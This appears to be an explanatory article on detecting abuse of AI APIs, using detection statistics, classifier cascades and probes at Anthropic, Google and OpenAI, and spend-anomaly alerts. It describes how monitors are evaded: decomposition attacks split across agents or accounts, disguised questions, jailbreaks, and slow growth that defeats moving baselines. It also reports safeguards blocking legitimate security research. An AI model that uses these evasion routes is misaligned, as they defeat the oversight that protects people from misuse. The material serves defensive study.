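# Detecting abuse of AI APIs by combining heuristics and tracking requests over time

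## What abuse of an AI API looks like and why one request is often not enough to see it

An application programming interface (API) is a set of rules by which one program can use another, usually over the internet. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to their language models through APIs. A customer's program sends text to the provider and gets back the model's reply. Each such call is a *request*, and a request together with its reply is an *exchange*. The customer first opens an account, and the provider issues keys for it. A key is a long secret string that the program sends with each request so that the provider knows which account to bill. An account can have many keys. Many accounts belong to businesses whose apps forward text from thousands of people, so the provider often knows who pays for a request but not who wrote it.

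Providers forbid some uses of their models and try to spot the customers who break the rules. A lot of abuse consists of requests that are individually fine, so checking each request separately and stopping the bad ones would miss it.

### Kinds of abuse

The most familiar kind is harmful assistance, where a customer uses the model for help with something dangerous or criminal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, covers cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and weapons work. Sometimes the purpose is clear from the request, but in one of the fraud cases it was not. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and had Claude, Anthropic's model, play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked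 with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the investigators concluded that the deception and the money-making were "not visible from inside any exchange". However, most of the accounts came through proxy networks that resell access from China, and Anthropic notes that its general checks on fraudulent accounts often catch such customers.

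Bulk copying of the model mainly hurts the provider. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, and labs routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes a distillation attack when someone collects the answers in bulk, without permission, to train a rival. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A single exchange in such a collection can be an ordinary coding question and its answer. Even the volume looks modest when spread across the accounts, at an average of fewer than 700 exchanges each.

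Thieves also steal a company's API keys, or break into its cloud account, and run models at its expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which uses that name for the practice, puts victims' fraudulent bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. One thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the owner of the keys with nearly $1 million in charges, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). The keys supplied a service that resold unlimited use of top models for about $60 a month. Theft can also overlap with harmful assistance. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool sold to run on stolen keys, so the attacks appear in the provider's records under an innocent customer's name.

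Most of the large cases involve coordinated fake accounts. Proxy services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then route other people's requests through them, so one operation looks like thousands of unrelated small customers. Banning the accounts doesn't necessarily stop the operation. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

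### The vocabulary of detection

A *heuristic* is a simple rule that signals possible abuse, such as "volume doubled overnight". Sudden activity on a dormant AI service is another possible sign, because in several incidents that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated, intruders switched on AI services that the victim had switched off. A *classifier* is a trained model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. Someone has to choose the *threshold*, the score above which a text is flagged. A *monitor* is any system of heuristics, classifiers or language models that watches traffic and raises flags.

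*Recall* is the share of abusive cases that a monitor flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both, so neither number means much alone. For example, a monitor that flags everyone has perfect recall but also flags every innocent case. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly abusive, and it matters most to a customer who has lost an account.

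An error rate is hard to interpret unless we know whether a "case" is a request, a conversation or an account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) counts false positives per conversation but recall per attack campaign, and it treats a campaign as caught if the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests. That is reasonable, but the two rates have different denominators. A worse example is the Alan Turing Institute's short guide *API Usage Pattern Monitoring*, which gives the false positive rate of anomaly detection as "often 20-40%" with no source or unit. If this means that 20–40% of innocent accounts are flagged, the technique is useless for banning anyone, but if it means that 20–40% of alerts are false, most providers would be very pleased with it.

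Monitors also differ in how much history they use. A *stateless* monitor judges each request alone, while a *stateful* one also uses earlier requests. Chat programs normally resend the conversation so far with every new message, so a stateless monitor can still score the whole conversation. It has no access to the customer's other conversations or to anyone else's.

### Why a good check still flags mostly innocent people

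The *base rate* is how common abuse is in the traffic before any check. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive, and runs a very good check, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% per account. The check catches 90 of the 100 abusers, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 accounts, which is about 1,000 innocent customers. Precision is therefore 90 out of roughly 1,090, or about 8%.

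When abuse is this rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision to only 9%, while cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would increase it to 47%.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that misuse is rare in the real world but common in benchmarks built to study it. One part of their own test set has 582 harmful conversations and 583 harmless ones, so they report recall at a false positive rate below 10% per conversation and avoid metrics that depend on the proportion of harmful conversations. That limit is suitable for comparing monitors but too high for live traffic. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have 90% precision on that part of the test set, but under 0.1% if one conversation in 10,000 were abusive.

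Providers publish little data that could be used to estimate the precision of their bans. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts across its services between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about one appeal in ten and about 0.4% of all bans. The 0.4% only includes mistakes that the company conceded on appeal, and some wrongly banned people leave without appealing. A large share of the bans may also be of fake accounts created in bulk, which are much easier to judge correctly than what someone was asking for.

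### Adding up weak evidence

A provider can get more evidence by running several different checks on the same exchange, or by running one check over a longer period and counting how often it flags something. The second option works surprisingly well even when the check is poor.

A check that flags 0.1% of innocent requests and only 1% of abusive ones is nearly useless on a single request, since it misses 99% of abuse. If every account sends 1,000 requests, an innocent account averages 1 flag and an abusive one averages 10. If flags are rare and independent of each other, the actual counts follow the Poisson distribution, so an account that averages λ flags has exactly *k* flags with probability λ^*k* · e^(−λ) / *k*!. For an innocent account λ is 1, so the chance of no flags is e^(−1), about 37%. A rule that bans accounts at the first flag would therefore ban the other 63% of innocent accounts.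 The unit of a false positive rate matters because 0.1% per request becomes 63% per account under this rule.

Requiring at least 6 flags changes the picture. About 93% of abusers reach that count, against about 0.06% of innocents. Applied to the million accounts from before, different rules come out like this:

| Flags needed for a ban | Abusers banned (of 100) | Innocents banned (of 999,900) | Precision |
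|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 632,000 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 100 | about 80,000 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 93 | about 590 | 14% |
| 8 | 78 | about 10 | 88% |

Requiring eight flags instead of six lets 15 more abusers through and spares about 580 innocent customers. It also delays detection. An abusive account needs about 600 requests on average to collect six flags and 800 to collect eight, and the provider has answered most of them by then. That delay may be tolerable for a slow scam, but not when a single request can yield something dangerous.

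The number of flags also depends on volume. An innocent business that sends 10,000 requests would get 10 flags on average, the same as an abuser who sends 1,000. A usable rule has to account for the number of requests as well as the number of flags. Cumulative sums do this, among other things.

### When the flags are not independent

The table assumes that flags are independent, so one flag on an innocent account doesn't make another more likely. In practice, mistakes cluster on the same accounts. For example, a legitimate security researcher sends similar requests every day, and a classifier that mistakes one of them for an attack will probably mistake later ones too.

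Suppose 1% of innocent accounts belong to such researchers, a tenth of their requests raise a flag, and no other innocent account's requests ever do. The average flag rate over all innocent requests is still 0.1%. But each researcher now averages 100 flags in 1,000 requests, and the six-flag rule bans practically all 10,000 of them instead of 590 innocent accounts at random. Raising the threshold makes things worse. The researchers have ten times as many flags as the abusers, so the rule stops catching abusers before it stops banning researchers.

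Clustering also lowers recall. If half the abusers have found a wording that the classifier always misses and the other half get 20 flags each, the average is still 10 flags per abuser, but recall falls from 93% to about 50%.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in some new configuration options and getting an error about a suspected breach of the usage policy. OpenAI tells developers that it may temporarily limit access to its models if "certain thresholds are met" in its cybersecurity monitoring, and that legitimate security research may occasionally trigger this. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists "repeated violations" of the usage policy as one of the grounds for a ban.

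Counting more flags cannot fix this, because the extra flags carry almost no new information. Counting similar flags only once would help the researcher, but it would equally help an abuser who repeats one harmful act. Another option is to use information from outside the traffic. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security professionals prove who they are and describe their work, and the company relaxes its cyber safeguards for them in one of three tiers. Individuals can get only the lowest tier, and approved users may still be blocked from doing permitted work. The programme also generally requires Anthropic to retain their data, so their activity can still be checked later.

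### What to add up over

The worked example counted flags per account, and each abuser had only one account. If an abuser splits the same 1,000 requests evenly over ten accounts, each account gets one flag on average, the same as an ordinary innocent account. The six-flag rule then has a 0.06% chance of catching any given one of the ten. The provider still records about ten flags in total, but they are usually spread over too many accounts to trigger the rule.

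A monitor's *accumulation unit* is the scope over which it adds up evidence, such as a conversation, an account, a cluster of similar requests or all traffic. Two useful questions about any monitor or incident are what the unit was and how easily the abuser could move activity outside it.

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and joins the answers elsewhere. The harm exists only in the combination, so a monitor can detect the attack only if it groups the right requests.

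*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes two real cases of harm spread over harmless-looking requests. Before an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the perpetrator had asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The natural way to detect such a case is to track each account's requests over time, although many innocent people ask about fireworks and the pattern is easy to see in hindsight. In the other case, people used language models to draft cover letters and interview answers in a scheme to win remote jobs under false identities. Any job seeker might make the same requests, so only a comparison across many users could reveal the scheme.

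A distillation campaign can spread its requests over thousands of accounts. At its peak, by Anthropic's count, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account per day, which a moderately busy business app could also produce, so the abuse is much easier to see in the total than in any one account. To add the accounts up, the provider first needs *linkage*, evidence that they belong to one actor, such as a shared payment method. Even all of one provider's traffic may not show the whole campaign. A joint advisory from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), on distillation by Chinese AI developers warns that these companies spread their operations over several providers and platforms "to avoid single-point detection".

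When a key is stolen, the account is too large a unit to track. The thief's requests mix with the owner's legitimate ones, a long clean history makes the abuse harder to detect, and banning the account punishes the victim. Tracking the key is better, preferably over hours because the bill grows quickly.

Larger units of analysis require the provider to store more of what its customers write, which raises privacy problems, and to search those records fast enough not to delay every request. They also collect more flags on innocent activity. A cluster of all the security questions on a platform will include every honest researcher who asks one, along with real attackers.

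## Combining several checks on one exchange: staged classifiers at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

Keeping and searching customers' past requests is expensive and intrusive, so providers first try to learn as much as they can from the current exchange, usually by running more than one detector on it. How much an extra detector helps depends on the rule for combining the results and whether the detectors make the same mistakes.

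### Four ways to combine detectors

Suppose two detectors each have 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate per exchange, and their errors are independent. If the provider flags an exchange when either detector fires, it misses only the abuse that both miss, which is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so recall rises to 96%. But the false positive rate nearly doubles to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, because either detector can wrongly flag an innocent exchange. If the provider requires both to fire, recall drops to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, while the false positive rate falls a hundredfold to 0.01%.

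| Rule | Recall if independent | False positive rate if independent | Recall if they always agree | False positive rate if they always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 80% | 1% | 80% | 1% |
| Flag if either fires | 96% | 1.99% | 80% | 1% |
| Flag only if both fire | 64% | 0.01% | 80% | 1% |

When the detectors always agree, the second one adds nothing, whichever rule is used. Real pairs fall somewhere in between. Flagging an exchange when either detector fires makes sense if a flag only leads to a closer look, and requiring both makes sense if it leads to a refusal or a ban.

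Counting flags ignores how good each detector is. A more careful method weights each result by how much more often abusive exchanges produce it than innocent ones do. That ratio is 0.80 / 0.01 = 80 for a flag and 0.20 / 0.99, about 0.2, for no flag. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an exchange is abusive are the odds before any check multiplied by the ratio for each independent result. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and the logarithm of each ratio is called the *log-likelihood ratio*. A flag adds ln 80 = 4.38 to the log odds, and no flag subtracts about 1.60.

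Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is abusive. The total starts at ln(1/10,000) = −9.21, and two flags raise it to −0.45, which is odds of 0.64 to 1, or a probability of about 39%. If only one of the two checks flags the exchange, the probability is about 0.16%.

With two equally good yes-or-no detectors, the total can take only three values, so putting a threshold on it gives the same result as flagging an exchange when either detector fires or when both do. Adding weighted scores becomes useful when the detectors differ in quality or return graded scores. Many classifiers return a probability *p*, and its *logit*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), is already a logarithm of odds. Engineers can therefore add logits from different classifiers, giving more weight to the better one.

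The sum counts every flag as independent evidence, so it is overconfident when the detectors are correlated. If two detectors always agree, the second flag adds no information and the true probability stays at about 0.8%, but the sum still gives 39%. Partial overlap also makes the sum far too high. Suppose both detectors fire on 70% of abusive exchanges, and a fifth of the innocent exchanges that set off one also set off the other. The ratio for two flags is then 0.70 / 0.002 = 350 instead of 6,400, and the probability is about 3.4%. A provider can control the false positive rate by choosing the threshold from the measured flag rate on real traffic instead of reading the total as a probability, but correlated detectors still provide less evidence than independent ones.

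A cascade combines detectors mainly to save money. Suppose stage one costs 1 unit per request and passes on 5% of the traffic, including 95% of the abuse. Stage two costs 20 units per request and catches 90% of the abuse that reaches it. The cascade costs 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per request, compared with 20 for running stage two on everything, and its overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

This is in effect the "both" rule, except that stage two, which takes more compute, runs only when stage one flags the exchange. Stage two therefore can't catch any abuse that stage one misses. Stage one can flag exchanges liberally, because a flag from it alone doesn't lead to a refusal. It also makes stage two's job easier by raising the share of abuse among the exchanges stage two checks from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 530.

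### Anthropic: a probe on every exchange

Anthropic's earlier design, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), put one classifier on the request and another on the reply. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permissible content. The classifiers targeted help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that this system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its use.

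It could also miss attacks that were recognizable only when the question and answer were read together. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a long harmless text, or get the model to answer in code words that mean nothing without the question. These disguises make the model less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 fell from 74% correct to 49% under one disguise and 32% under another. The gap between the two is worrying because it suggests that attackers can look for disguises that reduce accuracy less.

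The researchers therefore replaced the request classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which scores the reply as the model writes it, together with the request. Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the new classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair.

In the cascade, a small model screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model about three times its size. This cut compute by a factor of 5.4, although a newer and more efficient second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of 3 by itself. The first stage used a third as much compute per exchange as the second, but it ran on every exchange and so accounted for 77% of the total. Further savings had to come from there.

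The replacement was a *probe*, a small formula applied to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The guarded model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the difference for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs roughly 8 billion. During training, the probe's score is averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't cause a whole reply to be flagged.

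On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Adding their scores worked much better than using either alone, and better than adding the scores of two text classifiers. This fits the general rule that combining detectors helps more when their scores are less correlated, since the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores had with each other. All three were trained on the same kind of examples, so the difference presumably comes from their inputs: the probe uses the guarded model's internal state, while the text classifiers use only the text.

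In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. For those exchanges, the system bases its decision on 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic tested the system for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a *shadow deployment*, meaning that it processed live requests without acting on them, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Hardly any of these can have been requests for weapons, so 0.05% is close to the false positive rate per request. At that rate, a business with typical traffic that sends 1,000 requests a day would have one wrongly blocked every two days, on average.

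Anthropic paid outside testers up to $35,000 to break each design. A serious weakness here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
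| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cost saving is by far the best supported of these results. The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is much lower than the original's 0.38%, but both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The original design also reached 0.073% when the team rebuilt it for this comparison, so much of the improvement over 0.38% didn't come from the new architecture.

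The evidence on robustness is thin because the counts are so small. By the Poisson formula, 198,000 attempts would reveal at most one weakness about half the time in a system exactly as robust as the two-classifier cascade, and about 12% of the time in one as weak as the old pair. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding an attack that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. They also found no attack on the two-classifier cascade that matched an unguarded model's detail on every question, but experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many forbidden questions, using a lot of effort and automated tools. The developers also learned that ordinary infrastructure bugs can create a vulnerability as effectively as a clever attack, and classifier recall figures don't account for such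 bugs.

### Google: a second opinion for doubtful cases

Google DeepMind's researchers had a harder task, because a request for help with a cyberattack can look almost identical to a request for help defending against one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that use only activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the request, including earlier turns of the conversation.

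Their main technical problem was long requests. Some contain nearly a million tokens of code, and an attacker can put a harmful instruction anywhere in it. A simple probe that averages its score over the whole text dilutes the instruction's effect on the score, and it missed 99% of such attacks. Taking the maximum score over all positions caught nearly all of them, but one probe of this kind flagged 82% of long innocent requests. Taking the maximum applies the "either fires" rule to every position, so a text with a million positions has a million chances to set off a false alarm. The team selected a probe that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which reduced both missed attacks and false alarms to a few percent.

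The table compares the selected probe with a prompted copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash that judges the text directly. All rates are per request.

| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *Innocent requests flagged* | | |
| Ordinary short coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Legitimate security conversations over several turns | 11.5% | 19.7% |
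| *Attacks missed* | | |
| Short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long requests | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that escalate over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe wrongly flags 0.7% of ordinary requests and 11.5% of legitimate security questions. This gap is partly deliberate, because the team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a legitimate security question when choosing thresholds. Security questions are a small share of traffic, so this is a sensible way to keep most customers happy, but it concentrates the errors on the security researchers from the worked example of clustered flags.

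The probe and the language model fail on different attacks, so combining them should help. Google's cascade sets two thresholds on the probe's score. It accepts the probe's verdict when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the requests in between to the language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide and overlap. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of a cascade that beats Flash at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's. If the requests sent to Flash were of average length, 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so either the uncertain requests are shorter than average or the two figures describe different settings.

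Unlike Anthropic's cascade, this one never gives the strongest flags a second look. That saves money, but a confident mistake by the probe stands.

Google has used these findings to put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets, and the team weighted them to choose a design, not to estimate how many real customers it would inconvenience. The researchers also say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

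### OpenAI: topic first, then judgement

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes monitors for biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity. Fast classifiers scan the messages in every conversation and decide only whether the content concerns one of those areas. If any classifier fires, the content goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to classify replies within a taxonomy of threats and block high-risk replies. The first tier therefore uses the "either" rule, and the two tiers form a cascade.

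Screening by topic is easier than screening for harm, and it probably makes evasion harder too, because an attacker has to hide the whole subject and not only the bad intent. But by design, the first tier also sends the reasoner ordinary requests from biology students and system administrators, so the reasoner has to separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

For the two more capable models in the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI added classifiers on the model's activations. In higher-risk uses, these can pause a reply partway through while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. If it isn't, the reply resumes, so a false alarm from the classifiers delays the reply instead of blocking it.

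OpenAI measured recall on a deliberately difficult set of examples, some from production traffic and some synthetic:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Check on the reply | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" counts a case as caught when either check catches it, the overall figures show that the two checks' errors are correlated. Two independent checks with the recall of the cybersecurity pair would together catch about 95% of cases. The actual pair catches 80.6%, less than a point more than the check on the reply alone, so the two checks evidently miss nearly the same cases. In biology, independent checks would together catch 98.7%, so the overlap is smaller but still present. The correlation is unsurprising, since the same monitor makes both judgements.

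OpenAI does try to keep one pair of safeguards independent. It trains the model's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from the classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". The system card has no measurement of how well this worked.

The recall figures also come without a false positive rate or a running cost, so the monitor can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. A system that escalates everything about chemistry could have high recall but be very frustrating to use. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It also lets users of its own apps easily retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model, which suggests that it expects to block a fair number of harmless prompts.

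This system did worse in testing than Anthropic's, though its testers had an easier task. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round, often within hours, and these seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Unlike real attackers, its staff could see the safety reasoner's chain of thought, the exact wording of the policy and live classifier labels. OpenAI worked to fix the specific attacks, but the institute expects to find similar ones. Using an attack found by OpenAI's own automated search, the model solved 83% of tasks on a hacking benchmark with blocking switched off and 10% with the safeguards on. Further fixes reduced the 10% to 0%.

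OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two-tier monitor on a more dangerous model, the first that OpenAI rates at the highest level of cyber capability in its risk framework. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but the company's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it then addressed. In tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio, the safeguarded Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also blocked 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. This false positive rate would presumably be far lower on ordinary traffic than on requests chosen for the test, since few customers ask about anything close to what the model should refuse.

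### How an account's record changes the odds

OpenAI also uses some evidence from earlier exchanges when handling later ones. Accounts that reach set risk thresholds in its monitors may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. The company can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, point the user to a programme for verified professionals, restrict access to sensitive capabilities, or ban the account. With Astra, higher-risk accounts get a model that refuses most cyber requests with both defensive and offensive uses, and a monitor that uses more context.

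In terms of log-likelihood ratios, this changes the starting odds. If the provider knows nothing about an account, one flag from the detector in the worked example raises the probability of abuse from 1 in 10,000 to 0.8%. If the account's record already justifies odds of 1 to 100, the same flag raises it to 44%, which makes it reasonable to act on the flag even though the detector itself hasn't improved.

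When one account serves many people, the customer can attach a safety identifier to each request so that OpenAI can tell which end user sent it and act against that person without acting against the whole app. This depends on the customer using the identifier. OpenAI concedes that enforcement by account is a coarse tool, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work that doesn't look related to cybersecurity.

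### Harm that no single exchange contains

All of these systems depend on something in the exchange being more common among abusers than among innocent customers. A decomposition attack tries to remove that difference. If innocent programmers send a certain request as often as attackers do, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so neither a better classifier nor more detectors can extract evidence of abuse from that request.

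Brown and colleagues tested a language-model monitor that judges one agent's context at a time. When an attacker split a hacking task into steps within a single context, the monitor caught essentially every attempt, with a modest false positive rate. It caught only about 20% when the attacker gave the steps to separate agents, each with only a narrow piece of the job. OpenAI now assesses cyber risk for Astra at the level of whole operations, reasoning that a user can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

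In practice, each piece is usually at least slightly more common among attackers than among other customers. If it is 1.2 times as common, it adds only 0.18 to the total, which is too little for any threshold on a single exchange to catch. About 50 such requests would cancel the starting value of −9.21 and make abuse as likely as not, if they were independent and the provider knew they belonged together.

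## Alerts on unusual usage: moving baselines and cumulative sums

Cost is the easiest evidence to add up over many requests, since the billing system already records it and nobody has to read a customer's text to use it. Deciding what counts as unusual is difficult because normal usage differs widely between customers and changes over time.

### Cloudflare's three conditions

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers AI Gateway, a service that businesses place between their own staff and software and the AI models they pay for. The defender here is the customer, which monitors its own users. In August 2026 Cloudflare added alerts on abnormal spending. According to Cloudflare's *Track AI spend and catch anomalous usage with User Insights* (2026), a sudden jump above a user's own pattern is often the first sign of a stolen credential or a misbehaving agent (a program in which a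 model acts with little supervision).

Lu, Johnson and Kumar, in *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, explain how the company chose the rule. It adds up cost over a session, meaning a run of related requests, and a session triggers an alert only if its cost meets all of these conditions:

- It is more than twice the user's own 95th percentile, the amount that 95% of that user's sessions in the last 30 days stayed below. This avoids false alarms about heavy users whose routine sessions are expensive.
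- It is above the 99th percentile for the whole company. This avoids alerts on large relative jumps that involve little money, such as an $8 session from someone who usually spends $2.
- It is above a minimum dollar amount. This avoids alerts on a tiny user whose costs rise 500-fold to a few cents.

In Cloudflare's own traffic, the vast majority of sessions cost well under $10. The 95th percentile was $20 and the 99th was $200.

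Since all the conditions must hold, they amount to one limit per user, the highest of the three amounts. At Cloudflare that limit is at least $200 for everyone, and the personal baseline raises it only for users whose own 95th percentile is above $100. Lu and colleagues' rule would therefore not flag their own example in favor of personal baselines, in which an agent that always spends $5 suddenly runs a $50 session. They argue that a fixed threshold could miss this tenfold change, but $50 is also far below their $200 minimum.

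The dollar floor probably has little effect at a company with a 99th percentile of $200. It matters more at a company where even the most expensive 1% of sessions cost little. Cloudflare's product documentation, *User Insights*, lists only the other two conditions.

Lu and colleagues plot the sessions that meet the conditions, but they don't report what share of alerts were theft (precision) or what share of thefts the rule caught (recall). The second condition limits alerts to about 1% of sessions. False alarms do little harm because the system blocks nothing and only shows the session to an administrator. Sometimes an alert leads to advice for a developer who pastes a whole codebase into every prompt.

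Session totals are a poor way to detect resold access. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, has investigated stolen keys used to run services with many customers. If each customer's requests form a separate session, every session can be cheap even though the key's total cost is very high. Cloudflare's dashboard also lists users whose total cost is at least twice the median. That list would include such a key, but also every honest heavy user.

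The personal baseline also requires knowing who sent each request. Without that, the gateway puts all usage under one anonymous user. The gateway can't count traffic that bypasses it, so if a thief uses the provider's key to call the provider directly, only the provider's records show the usage.

### A baseline that rises with the abuse

The 30-day window moves forward every day, so an honest user whose work gradually becomes more expensive doesn't set off alerts forever. This also helps an abuser whose usage grows slowly avoid alerts.

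Suppose a user runs the same number of sessions every day, all sessions on one day cost the same, and the cost rises by 5% a day. After a month, each session costs more than four times as much. But the most expensive 5% of the last 30 days' sessions are those of the last day and a half, so the 95th percentile is what a session cost about two days ago. Today's sessions cost only about 10% more than that, and the first condition requires them to cost 100% more, so this growth never triggers an alert.

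The baseline also adapts to a sudden jump. If a user had 600 sessions in the window and a thief adds 32 expensive ones, the thief's sessions make up more than 5% of the total. The 95th percentile is then the cost of one of the thief's sessions, so the alerts stop even though the theft continues. An administrator who ignores the first 30 or so alerts may not get any more.

A fixed limit doesn't have this problem. Cloudflare also lets customers set dollar budgets by user, team or model, and by default the gateway blocks further requests when the budget runs out. However, a budget has to be well above normal usage to avoid blocking legitimate requests, so abuse can continue if total usage stays under the budget.

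### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect a small rise that never crosses a fixed daily limit. Page published the method in 1954, and manufacturers use it to detect small shifts in a production process. It keeps one running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here *x*(*t*) is the usage on day *t*, *m* is the normal average, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. *S*(*t*) is the running total at the end of day *t*. The total starts at 0, and the alarm goes off when it passes a threshold, *h*.

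The max(0, …) stops the total from going below zero. Without it, a year of normal usage would build up a large negative total, and abuse would have to cancel that before the alarm could go off.

Suppose an account spends $100 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $10. A common choice is to set *k* to half a standard deviation and *h* to five standard deviations, which gives *k* = $5 and *h* = $50. A normal day then changes the sum by −$5 on average. If abuse raises average usage to $110, each day adds 110 − 100 − 5 = $5 on average, so the sum should pass the $50 threshold after roughly ten days.

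*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, has a worked example with simulated data. Here are its first twelve values, rescaled to this example and rounded. The true average rises to about $113 on day 8.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage ($) | 80 | 112 | 102 | 121 | 90 | 100 | 105 | 120 | 119 | 119 | 111 | 114 |
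| Running total ($) | 0 | 7 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 29 | 43 | 49 | 58 |

An alarm set at $130 a day, three standard deviations above the average, never goes off. The most expensive day is day 4, before the change. But the CUSUM passes $50 on day 12, the fifth day of higher usage. It was last at zero on day 7, so an investigator would start with the logs from day 8. Day 8 is only a rough guide, because chance can keep the CUSUM slightly above zero for days before a real change.

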